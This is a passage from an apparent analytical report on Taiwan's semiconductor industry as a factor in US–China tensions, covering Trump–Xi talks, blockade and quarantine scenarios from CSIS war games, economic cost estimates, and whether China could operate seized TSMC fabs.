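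Much of the dispute concerned a $14 billion package of missiles, anti-drone weapons and air defences for Taiwan. Congress approved it in January, but Trump had not given final approval by November. He has said the package could serve as a "negotiating chip" with Beijing. *Trump asked Xi if China wanted to buy US arms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in September he played it down to Xi as one of many American arms sales. David Perdue, the US ambassador to China, said Trump had asked whether China would like to buy American weapons too (Finley, 2026, *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*).

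Chinese state media reported that Xi used the September talks to press Trump to oppose Taiwan independence. Opposing independence would go further than Washington's long-standing position of not supporting it, because it would put the United States against a choice that Taiwan's voters might make. The existing position leaves the question open and does not accept Beijing's claim to the island. Taiwan's foreign ministry criticised the Chinese account of the talks, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*.

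Before the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump said he expected Xi to raise Taiwan but would not bring it up himself (IBTimes UK's *Trump Lands in China Saying US Won't 'Insult' Beijing Over Chips*). Xi told him that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. Trump replied that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported both statements and had every reason to report a stronger commitment if Trump had made one. Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University in Shanghai, still called Trump's statement an important part of the talks. Taipei had said hours earlier that Taiwan was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026).

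The official American position on Taiwan therefore did not change, but holding back the weapons is a change in conduct. While the hold lasts, it leaves Taiwan less well armed, which lowers *W*, and it may lead Chinese planners to lower their estimate of *q*. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said he believed Washington fully understood the island's situation.

All this is a problem for Addison's prediction. He called intervention certain in 2001, and American companies need Taiwan's chips far more now than they did then. Yet an American president is willing to bargain over the island's weapons, so the dependence has not by itself produced a firmer commitment. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting treats Taiwan only as a matter of relations between the two states and never mentions chips. That fits the view that Beijing's motives are political, though China would be unlikely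 to announce a plan to cut off American AI.

### What evidence could tell the views apart?

Continued peace is very weak evidence either way on whether Taiwan's chips protect it. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% a year if the chips deter China and 2% a year if they have become a target. The chance of ten years without an attack would then be about 90% in the first case and 82% in the second, which is too close to favour either view by much. China also refrained from invading for decades before Taiwan became important in chipmaking.

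The timing of Chinese military pressure is more useful evidence. Beijing's largest exercises around Taiwan have tended to follow political events, such as Pelosi's visit in 2022, President Tsai's meeting with Pelosi's successor as House speaker in 2023 and Lai's inauguration in 2024. Washington's sweeping chip controls of October 2022 led to no exercise on that scale, and China has mostly retaliated against American chip policy with trade measures. This favours the view that politics, rather than chips, drives the pressure. A major exercise that followed a new chip rule or an American breakthrough in AI, without a political trigger, would support the argument that chips make Taiwan a target. However, exercises are public signals, and a government planning a surprise attack would have reasons to avoid them.

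If Beijing put Taiwan under economic pressure, the goods it targeted would also be evidence of its motives. In 2022 it spared chips, as one would expect if it worried about *L*. If it interfered with AI chips bound for the United States but let ordinary chips through to China, *R* would be the likelier motive. Heavy Chinese stockpiling of Taiwanese chips would be harder to interpret, because fear of American sanctions would lead to the same purchases.

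The opening of more Arizona fabs will test whether the United States protects Taiwan partly for its chips. American dependence on those chips will slowly decline while Taiwan's geography stays the same, so a matching decline in arms deliveries or military deployments would suggest that chips had been part of the reason for them. Changes of president will make the comparison harder to interpret. Survey researchers could isolate the effect of chips better by telling a random half of respondents that Arizona could supply them, then asking all respondents whether they would defend Taiwan, although the president would make that decision.

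The argument that chips make Taiwan a target depends on Xi and his advisers believing that AI will soon give the United States a decisive advantage, so evidence of what they expect from AI would be the most valuable. Foreign intelligence services may have some idea. Outside analysts have to rely on speeches, official documents and spending, which show that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI but not how soon it expects any country to gain a decisive lead.

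## How could Beijing cut off or coerce the supply?

Beijing could stop Taiwan's chip exports without landing troops or damaging a fab. Finished chips leave the island by air, so closing the airspace would cut off customers almost at once. Fuel for the island's power stations arrives by sea, and turning back the ships would shut down the fabs in about two months. China could also begin with inspections, leaving Taipei or Washington to decide whether to use force first.

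| Step | What stops moving | How soon the fabs feel it | Who must then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on firms and trade | Some Chinese parts and materials, some shipping | Months, if at all | Companies and Taipei: comply or find other partners |
| Coast guard quarantine | Most fuel and bulk cargo; chips can still fly out | Weeks, as gas and then coal run out | Taipei: accept inspections or use force |
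| Military blockade | Sea and air traffic in both directions | Exports stop at once, power runs short within weeks | Washington: intervene or let Taiwan come to terms |
| Missile strikes on Taiwan | Power, ports and airports as well | Hours to days | Washington and Tokyo: widen the war or limit it |
| Invasion | Everything | Probably the first day | Washington: fight or stay out |

### Pressure on firms and trade

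Taiwan depends on trade far more than China does. Its imports equaled 61% of its GDP in 2022, compared with 15% for China, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. The mainland supplies 37% of Taiwan's non-energy imports, and *Lights Out?* (2025), a CSIS study of blockade scenarios by Cancian and Heginbotham, estimates that Taiwanese manufacturing would shrink by about a fifth without them.

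Beijing could also punish foreign companies for doing business with Taiwan. Shipping lines would then have to choose between Taiwanese and Chinese ports, and the large ones would probably unload Taiwan's cargo in a third country.

Economic measures would have little effect on the fabs at first, because most of their critical tools and materials come from outside China. Cancian and Heginbotham consider such measures slow and unreliable, so their study starts at the next level of escalation.

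### A coast guard quarantine

Beijing could begin a quarantine by declaring that ships bound for Taiwan must first stop at a Chinese port for inspection. Its coast guard would board any that refused. Chinese officials would call this ordinary law enforcement on their own territory.

Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade is an act of war and a quarantine is not. He suggested that Beijing could justify a quarantine by alleging a breach of Chinese law, perhaps over the making or export of chips. China would probably also cite President Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba in 1962. Washington could answer that, under US naval doctrine, a quarantine aims to restore the previous situation, so the operation would not qualify if Beijing demanded political concessions.

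The coast guard would need to board few ships, because shipping experts interviewed for the CSIS study agreed that commercial lines would obey a Chinese notice. Almost all charter contracts also contain a clause that ends insurance cover in the area if fighting breaks out between permanent members of the UN Security Council, such as China and the United States.

Chips could still get out by air because they weigh so little. A bare 30-centimetre wafer weighs about 130 grams, so the 4.48 million wafers that TSMC shipped in the third quarter of 2026 weighed less than 600 tonnes in total, or a little over six tonnes a day. Packing adds weight, but one large cargo plane can carry more than 100 tonnes.

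China could close this gap by extending the inspections to aircraft. In a February 2026 report, Bloomberg Economics said China might require planes to disclose their cargo or land on the mainland first. Inspectors could then hold back accelerators meant for American data centres and let ordinary chips through to Chinese factories. This selective quarantine would harm Beijing much less than stopping all shipments.

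Resistance to it would also be hard to organise. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities, doubted at the CSIS launch that other countries would see a diversion of their ships as a threat to their existence. Escalation would therefore be left to Taipei, which could accept the inspections or fire on a coast guard that had not fired on anyone.

### A blockade, and the CSIS war games

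CSIS ran 26 war games, all set in 2028, to study the effects of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It uses "blockade" for every version, including those in which China's coast guard boards ships. In 21 games, the project's staff held each side to a fixed level of force for 20 simulated weeks. For each week, a set of models calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many reached Taiwan, and how their cargo affected electricity, industry and households. In the other five games, about 50 officers, former officials and scholars, none of them from China, played China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States and could escalate as they wished.

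The table shows seven of the fixed games, using the study's standard assumptions.

| What China does | Who resists, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coast guard and militia board ships | Taiwan's forces stay in their own waters | 13% of merchant ships get through; power falls below half of demand in week 9 |
| Coast guard and militia board ships | Taiwan's navy and air force attack them | Power never falls below 61%; conditions are normal by week 14 |
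| Submarines and mines sink ships | Taiwan fights alone | Power holds at about 80% for six weeks, then drops to a third by week 10 |
| Submarines and mines sink ships | US forces join in near Taiwan | Full power from week 7 |
| Missiles and aircraft also attack ships | US forces escort convoys near Taiwan | Taiwan's economy recovers by week 13; the US loses 25 warships |
| Forces also strike Taiwan itself and bases in the region | US forces fight only near Taiwan | Power reaches zero in week 5 and stays at or below 10% |
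| Forces also strike Taiwan itself and bases in the region | US forces also strike the Chinese mainland | Over 20,000 dead on the US side and 13,000 on China's; power has not recovered after 20 weeks |

At each level of force, one side was losing badly enough to want to escalate. When Taiwan held back, China nearly closed its ports just by boarding ships. When Taiwan fought, it destroyed hundreds of Chinese coast guard and militia vessels within weeks, so Beijing had to back down or send in the navy. Once Chinese submarines joined in, Taiwan could no longer cope, losing 40% of inbound ships even with a maximum effort and American munitions. Washington then had to send its own forces or accept a settlement on China's terms.

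That pressure also appeared in the five freely played games. Most teams were reluctant to escalate, but they answered each perceived provocation with a small one of their own, and the other side often misread the signal. Two games ended in full conventional war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. In two others, the players found or discussed a way out, ranging from agreeing to hold talks to surrendering outlying islands. Taiwanese citizens who played for Taiwan refused to discuss any concessions.

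Cancian and Heginbotham conclude that a blockade would bring China significant losses and risks. Their conclusion is convincing on military losses, but their war games cannot show which side would give up first. If Taipei gave in during the third week, Beijing would win with few losses. The researchers assumed that Taiwan would resist, excluded nuclear weapons, and did not try to predict how much hardship either population would bear.

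### How long could the fabs keep running?

Fuel is the weak point in nearly every game. Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy, and natural gas is hard to store. Cancian's team started from publicly reported stocks of 12 days of gas, 45 days of coal and 146 days of oil. (Taiwanese law required 11 days of gas in 2025 and raises the minimum to 14 in 2027.) The 12-day gas stock equals roughly ten large tanker loads, so Taiwan needs nearly one tanker a day. The team expects only two of these tankers to sail under Taiwan's flag in 2028.

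As a baseline, the team calculated what would happen if nothing reached the island. Gas runs out by the third week and electricity falls to 73% of normal. Other manufacturers lose half their output, but chip production continues because it has priority in the model. Coal runs out in week 9, electricity drops to 24% of normal, and the fabs stop along with almost all other industry.

At that point, however, Taiwan would still have enough electricity for TSMC. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) puts the company's 2024 consumption at 25,000 gigawatt-hours, around 8% of Taiwan's total. That is a third of the electricity left in week 9. The fabs stop in the model because the government keeps the remaining power for households and emergency services. A real government could decide otherwise, but it would have to justify giving one company a third of the supply while homes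 were without power. The choice would probably be harder than the model implies, because the model includes Taiwan's last nuclear plant, which closed in May 2025. Without the plant, the remaining supply would be about six percentage points lower.

Besides power, the study lists two conditions for the chip supply to continue. Aircraft must be able to carry the finished chips out, and either civilian planes must get permission to bring in hazardous chemicals and gases or military planes must carry them. Spare parts are light enough to fly in, but that would also require an open airport. If China closed the airspace as well as the sea, the fabs could process wafers only until their stocks of chemicals ran out, and they could not ship the finished chips.

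If Taiwan stockpiled two more weeks of fuel and prepared a rationing plan, the fabs would still be running at half capacity in week 12. Its plans to burn more gas and less coal would make it more vulnerable, and with that energy mix most economic activity would stop in week 7.

The Iran war of 2026 was a partial test of this. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. That cut off about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied gas and a third of its helium, which fabs use for cooling. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by around 70%.

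Epoch AI nevertheless predicted in April that chip production would continue, because TSMC could outbid almost anyone. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, roughly 3% of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten the fabs. Taiwan's government also said that a major gas producer had promised to supply it. The prediction appears to have been right, since TSMC had record shipments later in the year.

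The Hormuz closure made gas expensive, and TSMC can pay almost any price. In a blockade, however, paying more would not bring in tankers whose owners feared losing their ships. Commercial traffic had still not returned to Hormuz in any quantity six weeks after the closure began and a day after a ceasefire, which supports the CSIS games' assumptions on this point.

### Missile strikes and invasion

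China could stop the fabs without hitting them by bombing the power grid. When it did this in the CSIS games and US forces could fight only near Taiwan, convoys brought imports back to normal by week 11, but the island still had hardly any electricity. In a variant where Taiwan had protected its grid and could repair it twice as fast, electricity averaged about 75% instead of 10%, so spare transformers may matter as much as warships for chip production.

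Strikes on Taiwan, or on American bases in the region, would also make restraint much harder. Japan hosts many of those bases, so it could end up in the war whether or not it wanted to defend Taiwan, and Beijing would then have less control over the conflict.

An invasion would combine all the earlier steps. Bloomberg Economics expects it to open with a massive missile campaign, cyberattacks and the cutting of undersea cables, while China's navy closes the island off. Many military targets are close to industrial areas, so even accurate missiles might damage fabs. Engineers might also refuse to go to work during a siege. Bloomberg Economics considers a war of a few months plausible if the United States intervenes. Without American help, Taiwan's defences would probably collapse quickly.

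A blockade would be a poor way to prepare for an invasion. In the CSIS games, blockades put other countries on alert and sometimes led China to lose forces it would have needed for the landing. If Beijing had already decided to invade, it would do better to start with the strikes.

### A forced sale of TSMC

*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), an essay for Rice University's Baker Institute, describes how Beijing might try to take control of TSMC while keeping the fabs running. In their scenario, the Chinese military starts live-fire drills around Taiwan in May 2027 and continues them on and off for months. Ships and aircraft have to stop in China for inspection. Xi personally assures TSMC's customers and suppliers that cargo for the fabs is safe, along with coal and gas for the power plants that serve them. Other traffic dries up, unemployment rises, and Washington decides not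 to send forces through the area.

By August, TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. The heads of SMIC and of China's state chip fund then call TSMC's chairman and offer to buy 51% of the company, which would cost $153 billion at that price. If TSMC and Taipei accept, Beijing promises to protect all traffic to and from the island. Otherwise, the drills may go on for weeks or months.

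The plan is clever because it gives the United States no obvious moment to intervene. It also gives TSMC's partners a reason to cooperate. Collins and Erickson fear that other governments would hesitate to cut off a Chinese-owned TSMC because their own economies would suffer, and they point to Western reluctance to sanction Russian oil. Even so, they call the scenario improbable, and several parts of it look weak:

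- **The shares.** TSMC's chairman cannot sell what belongs to others. According to the essay, investors based in the United States held 41% of the shares traded in Taipei. If American authorities froze those, Beijing would need nearly all the rest.
- **The approval.** Taiwan's government screens investments and fought off a Chinese state-backed company's bids for three packaging and testing firms in 2015. Collins and Erickson recommend a "golden share" that would give it a formal veto over a sale of TSMC. This would make a secret deal with the company impossible, but ministers under siege would still have to decide whether to use the veto.
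- **The staff and suppliers.** Engineers could leave, work slowly or sabotage equipment, and the United States and its partners could withhold software, machines and chemicals.
- **The price.** Investors would sell at less than half the old value only if they expected something worse. If Xi kept his promise to spare the fabs, some would hold on. TSMC is also worth far more now than when the essay appeared, so even a steep fall might leave it too expensive.

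This scenario assumes that Washington stays out for three months. If it did, Beijing would hardly need to buy TSMC. It could demand that Taipei take SMIC and Huawei off its list of restricted buyers, or that TSMC accept orders from Chinese AI chip designers again. Neither would require shareholders' agreement, and the Taiwanese government could present the concession as a trade measure. American export rules would still forbid the sales, so TSMC would have to choose which government to disobey. These smaller demands seem a more realistic danger than a takeover.

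### What China has rehearsed

China has practised the quarantine and the blockade openly. Its forces held the Justice Mission 2025 exercise on 29 and 30 December 2025, less than two weeks after the United States announced an $11.1 billion arms sale to Taiwan. The Irish Times' *China launches live-fire drills around Taiwan, simulating blockade of key ports* (2025) counts it as the sixth such exercise since 2022. Beijing called the exercise a warning to Taiwanese separatists and "external interference", and Taipei condemned it as military intimidation.

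The Chinese military announced ten hours of live fire in five zones around Taiwan and advised ships and aircraft to stay out, according to ARY News' *China says starts "major" military drills around Taiwan* (2025). The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged that the drills effectively simulated closing the routes to Kaohsiung, Keelung and Hualien, the Taipei Times reported. The coast guard was to operate a cordon across both entrances to the Taiwan Strait and down the island's east side, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Launches Massive Naval Drill Simulating Blockade of Taiwan* (2025). President Trump said he was not worried, because China held naval drills in the area "all the time".

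In early November 2026 China held another large exercise without announcing it. A senior Taiwanese security official, speaking anonymously, said more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels took part at one point, more than in Justice Mission 2025. According to The Straits Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*, the drills included simulated attacks on Taiwanese cities and brought together ships from three of China's regional commands. Beijing said the aircraft carrier involved was on "routine" exercises aimed at no country, and its defence ministry did not comment on the rest.

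The figure of 100 vessels comes from a government that wants the world to take the threat seriously, and no independent count has confirmed it. But a foreign intelligence source told Reuters that the silence seemed deliberate, because it let Beijing apply pressure without a diplomatic backlash. If large unnamed deployments become normal, Taiwan and the United States will find it harder to tell a drill from the start of a blockade. USCC's *Chapter 11* (2025), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, had already warned that constant activity near Taiwan, together with new landing ships and mobile piers, allowed China to blockade or invade with little notice.

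China has now held so many exercises without acting that another one is weak evidence of a decision to act.

### What would it cost?

Bloomberg Economics estimates how much GDP would fall in the first year of three possible crises.

| Fall in GDP | US–China war | Blockade | Higher tensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed) | 12.5% | – |
| China | 11% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
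| World | 9.6% | 5.3% | 0.2% |

In a war, South Korea would lose 23% of its GDP, Japan 14.7%, the European Union 10.9%, India 8% and the United Kingdom 6.1%. The world would lose about $10.6 trillion, a larger shock than the pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007–09.

The economists add up three kinds of damage. For chips, they assume that factories' output falls in line with their chip supply. Losing Taiwan removes 62% of advanced processor capacity and 31% of the rest, so a blockade cuts production of smartphones and similar goods by 60% and of cars and home electronics by 30%. For trade, they assume that the United States and China stop trading altogether in a war and impose 50% tariffs on each other in a blockade. For financial markets, they model a jump in uncertainty, which in a war is about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. If an industry suffers both a chip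 shortage and lost exports, they count only the larger loss. The 40% figure for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars rather than a result of the model.

Some of these choices probably make the estimates too high. The calculation covers a full year, although the report predicts that a blockade would end much sooner, and stockpiles could reduce the shortage. Other choices make the estimates too low for AI. The 62% covers many kinds of processor, whereas TSMC makes nearly all leading accelerators, and the model does not include a collapse in AI-driven stock prices. If every industry that needs chips stopped completely, the world would lose more than 15% in a war.

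Earlier estimates for a blockade are lower. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated a loss of about $2 trillion, or 2% of world GDP, from a blockade without lethal force, but called that a minimum. Bloomberg's 2024 estimate was $5 trillion.

The comparison between the first two columns may matter most to Beijing. A full blockade would cost China 8.9% of its GDP and a war 11%, so choosing a blockade over a war would spare its economy surprisingly little. A selective quarantine that kept Chinese factories supplied should cost China much less, which is another reason to expect Beijing to try that first.

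### How likely is each step?

Bloomberg Economics ranks its scenarios for the next five years without giving percentages. It considers higher tensions the most likely outcome. That scenario includes attempts to control the waters and airspace around Taiwan and what passes through them, so it would cover a mild quarantine. Bloomberg assigns a low probability to both a war and a total blockade. It calls a lasting reconciliation highly unlikely but doesn't expect the present situation to last either.

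Specialists disagree about how likely China is to take the more violent steps. Bonny Lin of CSIS and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations argue that Beijing sees force as a last resort. Lonnie Henley, a former US defence intelligence officer, expects China to hold back as long as its leaders believe unification is possible without war. If they stop believing that, he expects them to attack almost regardless of the consequences. The political scientists Michael Beckley and Hal Brands think the danger is already acute.

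One of the few published figures comes from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, which found that 65% of the experts it surveyed expected a conflict over Taiwan within ten years. This does not mean a 65% chance of war, because each of those experts could have thought a conflict only slightly more likely than not. The figure also does not separate a blockade from an invasion. Swift doubts that anyone can usefully place these events on a scale of likelihood, because so much depends on what else is happening in the world at the time.

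Which scenario deserves the most preparation also depends on both how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Based on Bloomberg's figures, a year-long blockade would cost the world about 26 times as much as a period of higher tensions. Even if the higher tensions were ten times as likely, the blockade would still have the higher expected cost.

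## Could China run the fabs if it took them?

Beijing could gain control of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan through a forced sale, a surrender under blockade or an invasion. It would then hold the chokepoint in advanced chips if it could run the fabs, but if nobody could, the chokepoint would disappear along with most of the supply. Leading-edge production would almost certainly stop after an invasion, and it might never resume under Chinese control. It could continue for months, and perhaps for years, after a settlement that kept the staff and the suppliers.

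### What a fab needs to keep running

The best-known answer is from Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman until 2024, who said on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* in July 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because an invasion would leave the factories inoperable. He said the fabs depend on "a real-time connection with the outside world" for chemicals, materials, spare parts and software diagnosis (Van Gerven, *TSMC chairman*).

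Liu had an obvious interest in discouraging an invasion, and he did not say how long a fab could last without that connection. TSMC publishes no such figure, and the other public evidence is thin. Unnamed people told Bloomberg in 2024 that EUV machines need so much upkeep that they "quickly" stop working without ASML's spare parts, according to TechCentral's version of the report. Yadav and Reason write in a Bristol AI Safety Centre study of Taiwan's options that the machines might not work properly for even a day without skilled staff.

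| What the fab needs | Main source | How long production lasts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and service for EUV machines | ASML, Netherlands | Not long; no published number |
| Parts and service for other tools | United States, Japan | No published number |
| Chemicals, gases and wafers | Largely Japan | Until stocks run out; no published number |
| Design software | United States, Germany | Existing products continue, new designs stop |
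| Customers and their designs | Mainly United States | Existing products continue, with fewer buyers |
| Engineers and technicians | Taiwan | Perhaps less than a day for EUV machines |
| Process recipes | TSMC's own records and staff | No production without them |
| Electricity | Taiwan's grid, on imported fuel | Stops at once; fuel lasts about nine weeks in the CSIS model of a total blockade |

Design software and customers would be the least urgent of China's needs. If it ignored property rights, China could keep making Nvidia's processors from layouts already at the fab, although it would still need memory from South Korea to turn them into accelerators.

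Taiwan's government has made much the same argument as Liu. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that China could not make chips if suppliers such as ASML cut Taiwan off, whatever the state of the plants. Even if China owned TSMC, he said, "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg" (Taiwan News). Tom's Hardware added that a seized fab would also need Applied Materials and KLA, two American toolmakers, and thought even production on existing processes would be interrupted.

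Interruptions do not always become permanent, however, and two Chinese memory makers had different outcomes after losing American support. Fujian Jinhua was still starting up its first fab when American suppliers withdrew in 2018, and it gave up within months. Yangtze Memory already had a working fab when its American service engineers left in October 2022, and it kept producing. But it had two advantages that a fab in occupied Taiwan might lack: it did not use EUV machines, and it could still buy from Japan and Europe.

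China could also keep the fabs running longer by stripping some machines to repair others. Russian airlines have kept many of their Boeing and Airbus jets flying this way since 2022, with the help of smuggled parts. TSMC has bought more EUV machines than any other chipmaker, according to TechCentral, so China would capture a large stock of parts. To illustrate with invented ratios, if one stripped machine could keep ten others running for a year, a fleet of 100 would shrink to about 51 in seven years. If it could keep only two others running, the fleet would shrink to about 44 in two years. Stripping would fail sooner if the same part wore out in every machine at once, and it would be useless if ASML had locked the machines.

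### Can ASML switch the machines off?

Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) is the main public source on disabling chipmaking machines remotely. According to its anonymous sources, American officials had privately asked the Dutch and Taiwanese governments what would happen to the machines if China attacked Taiwan. The sources also said that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable them remotely, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

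The claim is plausible because ASML already services and updates the machines, and those sources say it can force a shutdown as part of that work. But nobody has confirmed the claim on the record or demonstrated it publicly, and it applies only to EUV machines, not to the older ASML machines that can still make 7 nm chips.

A remote shutdown would matter most in the first weeks, because after that the machines would probably stop anyway for lack of parts and service. TSMC's staff do some of the routine maintenance under joint service contracts, so China could keep the machines running somewhat longer if it kept those staff at work.

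No public document identifies who would decide when to use the switch. An order given on the first reports of an attack could halt most of the world's AI chip production over a false alarm or a crisis that then passed. But if ASML or the Dutch government waited until they were certain of an attack, the data link to Taiwan might already be down. Taiwan's government would presumably also want a say, since TSMC owns the machines.

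### The broken nest

The American analysts McKinney and Harris (2021) propose that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invades, rather than rely on the machines failing by themselves. Their article, *Broken Nest*, appeared in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters* and takes its title from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

McKinney and Harris distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker that the attack will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces an attacker that it would regret even a successful attack. They think China could probably take Taiwan even if American forces intervened, so denial has become much less effective. They also reject threatening a war between the United States and China as punishment, because Beijing might not believe the threat and carrying it out would be ruinous.

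They would instead make conquest spoil Beijing's other goals, above all economic growth and stability at home. Chinese companies made only 6% of the chips that China used in 2020, so losing TSMC would cripple Chinese industry in the middle of a war. The proposal has several parts:

- Taiwan would announce that no invader will get its chip industry, and might set up a mechanism that destroys it automatically once an invasion is confirmed.
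- Taiwan would also threaten chip factories on the mainland with missiles, including SMIC's in Shanghai.
- The United States and its allies would promise refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and plan their evacuation.
- Washington would prepare a ban on chip exports to China, with South Korea and others taking part.
- The United States would meanwhile reassure Beijing that it does not support formal independence for Taiwan, so that continued peace costs China less.

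McKinney and Harris don't expect any single punishment to be enough to deter China, and they concede that the main challenge is making the threat to destroy the fabs credible. By the time Taipei had to carry it out, deterrence would already have failed. If Taiwan expected to win, it would want the fabs for its recovery. If it expected to lose, it would be destroying a bargaining chip and the livelihoods of people about to live under occupation. An automatic mechanism would solve this problem only by removing the chance to change course, and a false alarm could trigger it.

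McKinney and Harris cite as a precedent Sweden's threat in the Second World War to wreck the iron mines that Germany needed. But Sweden also kept selling Germany the ore, so Germany had something to lose by attacking. American export controls already keep TSMC's best AI chips from China, so wrecking TSMC's fabs would deprive China mainly of ordinary chips, which it increasingly makes itself.

The proposal also works against only one of Beijing's possible motives. In the earlier inequality, destroying the fabs removes any value China might get from running them and adds to its own chip losses, *L*, but it does not reduce *R*, the relative gain from cutting off American AI. If Beijing attacked mainly for *R*, Taiwan would help it achieve that aim by destroying the fabs.

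### Why Taipei rejects it

The idea became more widely known in October 2022, when Bloomberg reported on American contingency planning for TSMC. According to AppleInsider, some US officials favoured destroying the fabs over letting China have them, but the scenarios were hypothetical rather than final plans. Chen's remark about the golden hen was part of his reply. Without threatening to destroy anything, he argued that nobody needed to, because the suppliers could stop production from abroad.

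The idea surfaced again in May 2023, when Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, told a conference that the United States could warn China it would "blow up TSMC" if China invaded. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, objected immediately. Moulton had said he was not endorsing the idea, according to FTV News, but a clip without that qualification spread on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Chiu Kuo-cheng, Taiwan's defence minister, responded that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility (Taiwan News). Foreign Minister Joseph Wu said that media outlets reporting wide American support for bombing TSMC had fallen victim to Chinese "cognitive warfare" (Liberty Times).

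Only some of the alarm came from a misleading clip. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, had publicly argued several times for disabling or destroying TSMC if China invaded, according to an August 2026 commentary on the Taiwanese portal yam News. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that the United States and its allies would never let the fabs fall into Chinese hands. After headlines that America would bomb TSMC, he clarified three times that only the Chinese Communist Party would destroy it.

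Whether Taiwan or the United States destroys the fabs makes a large difference. McKinney and Harris want Taiwan to threaten to destroy them, and they warn Washington against anything that China would read as an act of war. An American strike on TSMC would be an attack on a partner, and Hioe (2023), writing in the Taiwanese magazine New Bloom, calls it an act of war that Taiwan's military would resist. He complains that such proposals ignore what Taiwanese people would do, and he expects China, through disinformation, and Taiwan's Beijing-friendly parties to exploit them.

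Even a threat by Taiwan alone to destroy the fabs could harm the island's defence. Yadav and Reason point out that if Washington advised Taipei to destroy them, Taipei might conclude that little American help was coming. Beijing could tell the Taiwanese public that it had tried to save their industry while "separatists" destroyed it. And with the fabs gone, the United States would have one less reason to fight for the island. Yadav and Reason also doubt that the threat would deter Beijing, given how much Taiwan matters to it politically. They consider quietly disabling some of the equipment more credible than demolition, though only as a last resort.

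The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying the fabs would help China, because Taiwan's military needs TSMC's chips for its missiles. This argument is weaker for a short war, which Taiwan would fight mostly with missiles it already had. A leading-edge wafer takes roughly three months to pass through a fab, and the chips would then have to be built into weapons.

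### Getting the engineers out

Evacuating TSMC's engineers would deny China the people who know how to run the fabs, and they could help build replacements elsewhere. According to AppleInsider, evacuation was the first priority in American planning scenarios. Chiu said in 2022 that Taiwan's military had never included an evacuation of TSMC engineers in its war games.

Evacuating TSMC's key staff would be feasible only before the fighting started. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, most of them in Taiwan. If 4,000 were indispensable and each left with three relatives, an airlift would need 46 flights with 350 seats each, which a large airport could handle in a day or two. But Chinese forces would close the airspace at the start of a war. An unnamed Chinese analyst told McKinney and Harris that the Chinese military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours. That sounds very optimistic, but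 even a much slower invasion would leave no time for an airlift after the first missiles.

Evacuating key staff earlier would hurt production as soon as they left, and other Taiwanese would see well-paid engineers flee while their country asked them to stay and fight. Yadav and Reason consider evacuation unlikely, because the organisers would have to identify the irreplaceable people correctly and those people would have to agree to go.

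Some TSMC engineers already work in Arizona, and any who are there when a war begins will be out of Beijing's reach. But they are far too few to replace the development teams in Taiwan.

### Cutting off the suppliers afterwards

Instead of demolishing the fabs, Chen proposed that foreign suppliers stop them after a takeover by withholding tools and materials. This does not require Taiwan to threaten its own factories, and governments can reverse it if China withdraws. The National Interest article also favors an embargo over demolition, but on chips for China rather than on inputs for Taiwan.

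An embargo on inputs is more likely to work because the supply chain has several chokepoints. Pham and Scholten argue that production breaks down if any essential supplier is missing. Beijing would therefore need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, any one of which could in principle stop leading-edge production. If each had an independent 30% chance of imposing a complete embargo, there would be a 66% chance that at least one did. But the decisions would not be independent, because allies would watch one another and Washington, so the chance could be closer to 30%.

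Yadav and Reason expect sanctions after an invasion but doubt that governments could sustain them, because everyone involved would suffer. That doubt seems better founded if the takeover left the fabs working. After a destructive invasion, the chip supply would already have stopped, so an embargo would do the suppliers' governments little further harm. If chips were still leaving Taiwan, the embargo itself would cause the shortage, and voters could blame the governments that imposed it.

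### When plant and staff stay in place

*Annexation of Taiwan* (Collins and Erickson, 2024), a Baker Institute study, compares one version of its forced-sale scenario with Germany's acquisition of the Škoda arms works in Czechoslovakia on the eve of the Second World War. In that version, Taiwan stays nominally sovereign, and Chinese state-controlled companies get TSMC with its fabs undamaged and its engineers still there.

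They think TSMC's workers would be a large part of what China gained. After 1945, the United States brought in more than 1,600 German rocket specialists under Operation Paperclip, and the US Army estimated that their experience saved its programmes ten years. China would get TSMC's entire workforce along with its factories, and could add its own engineers and money.

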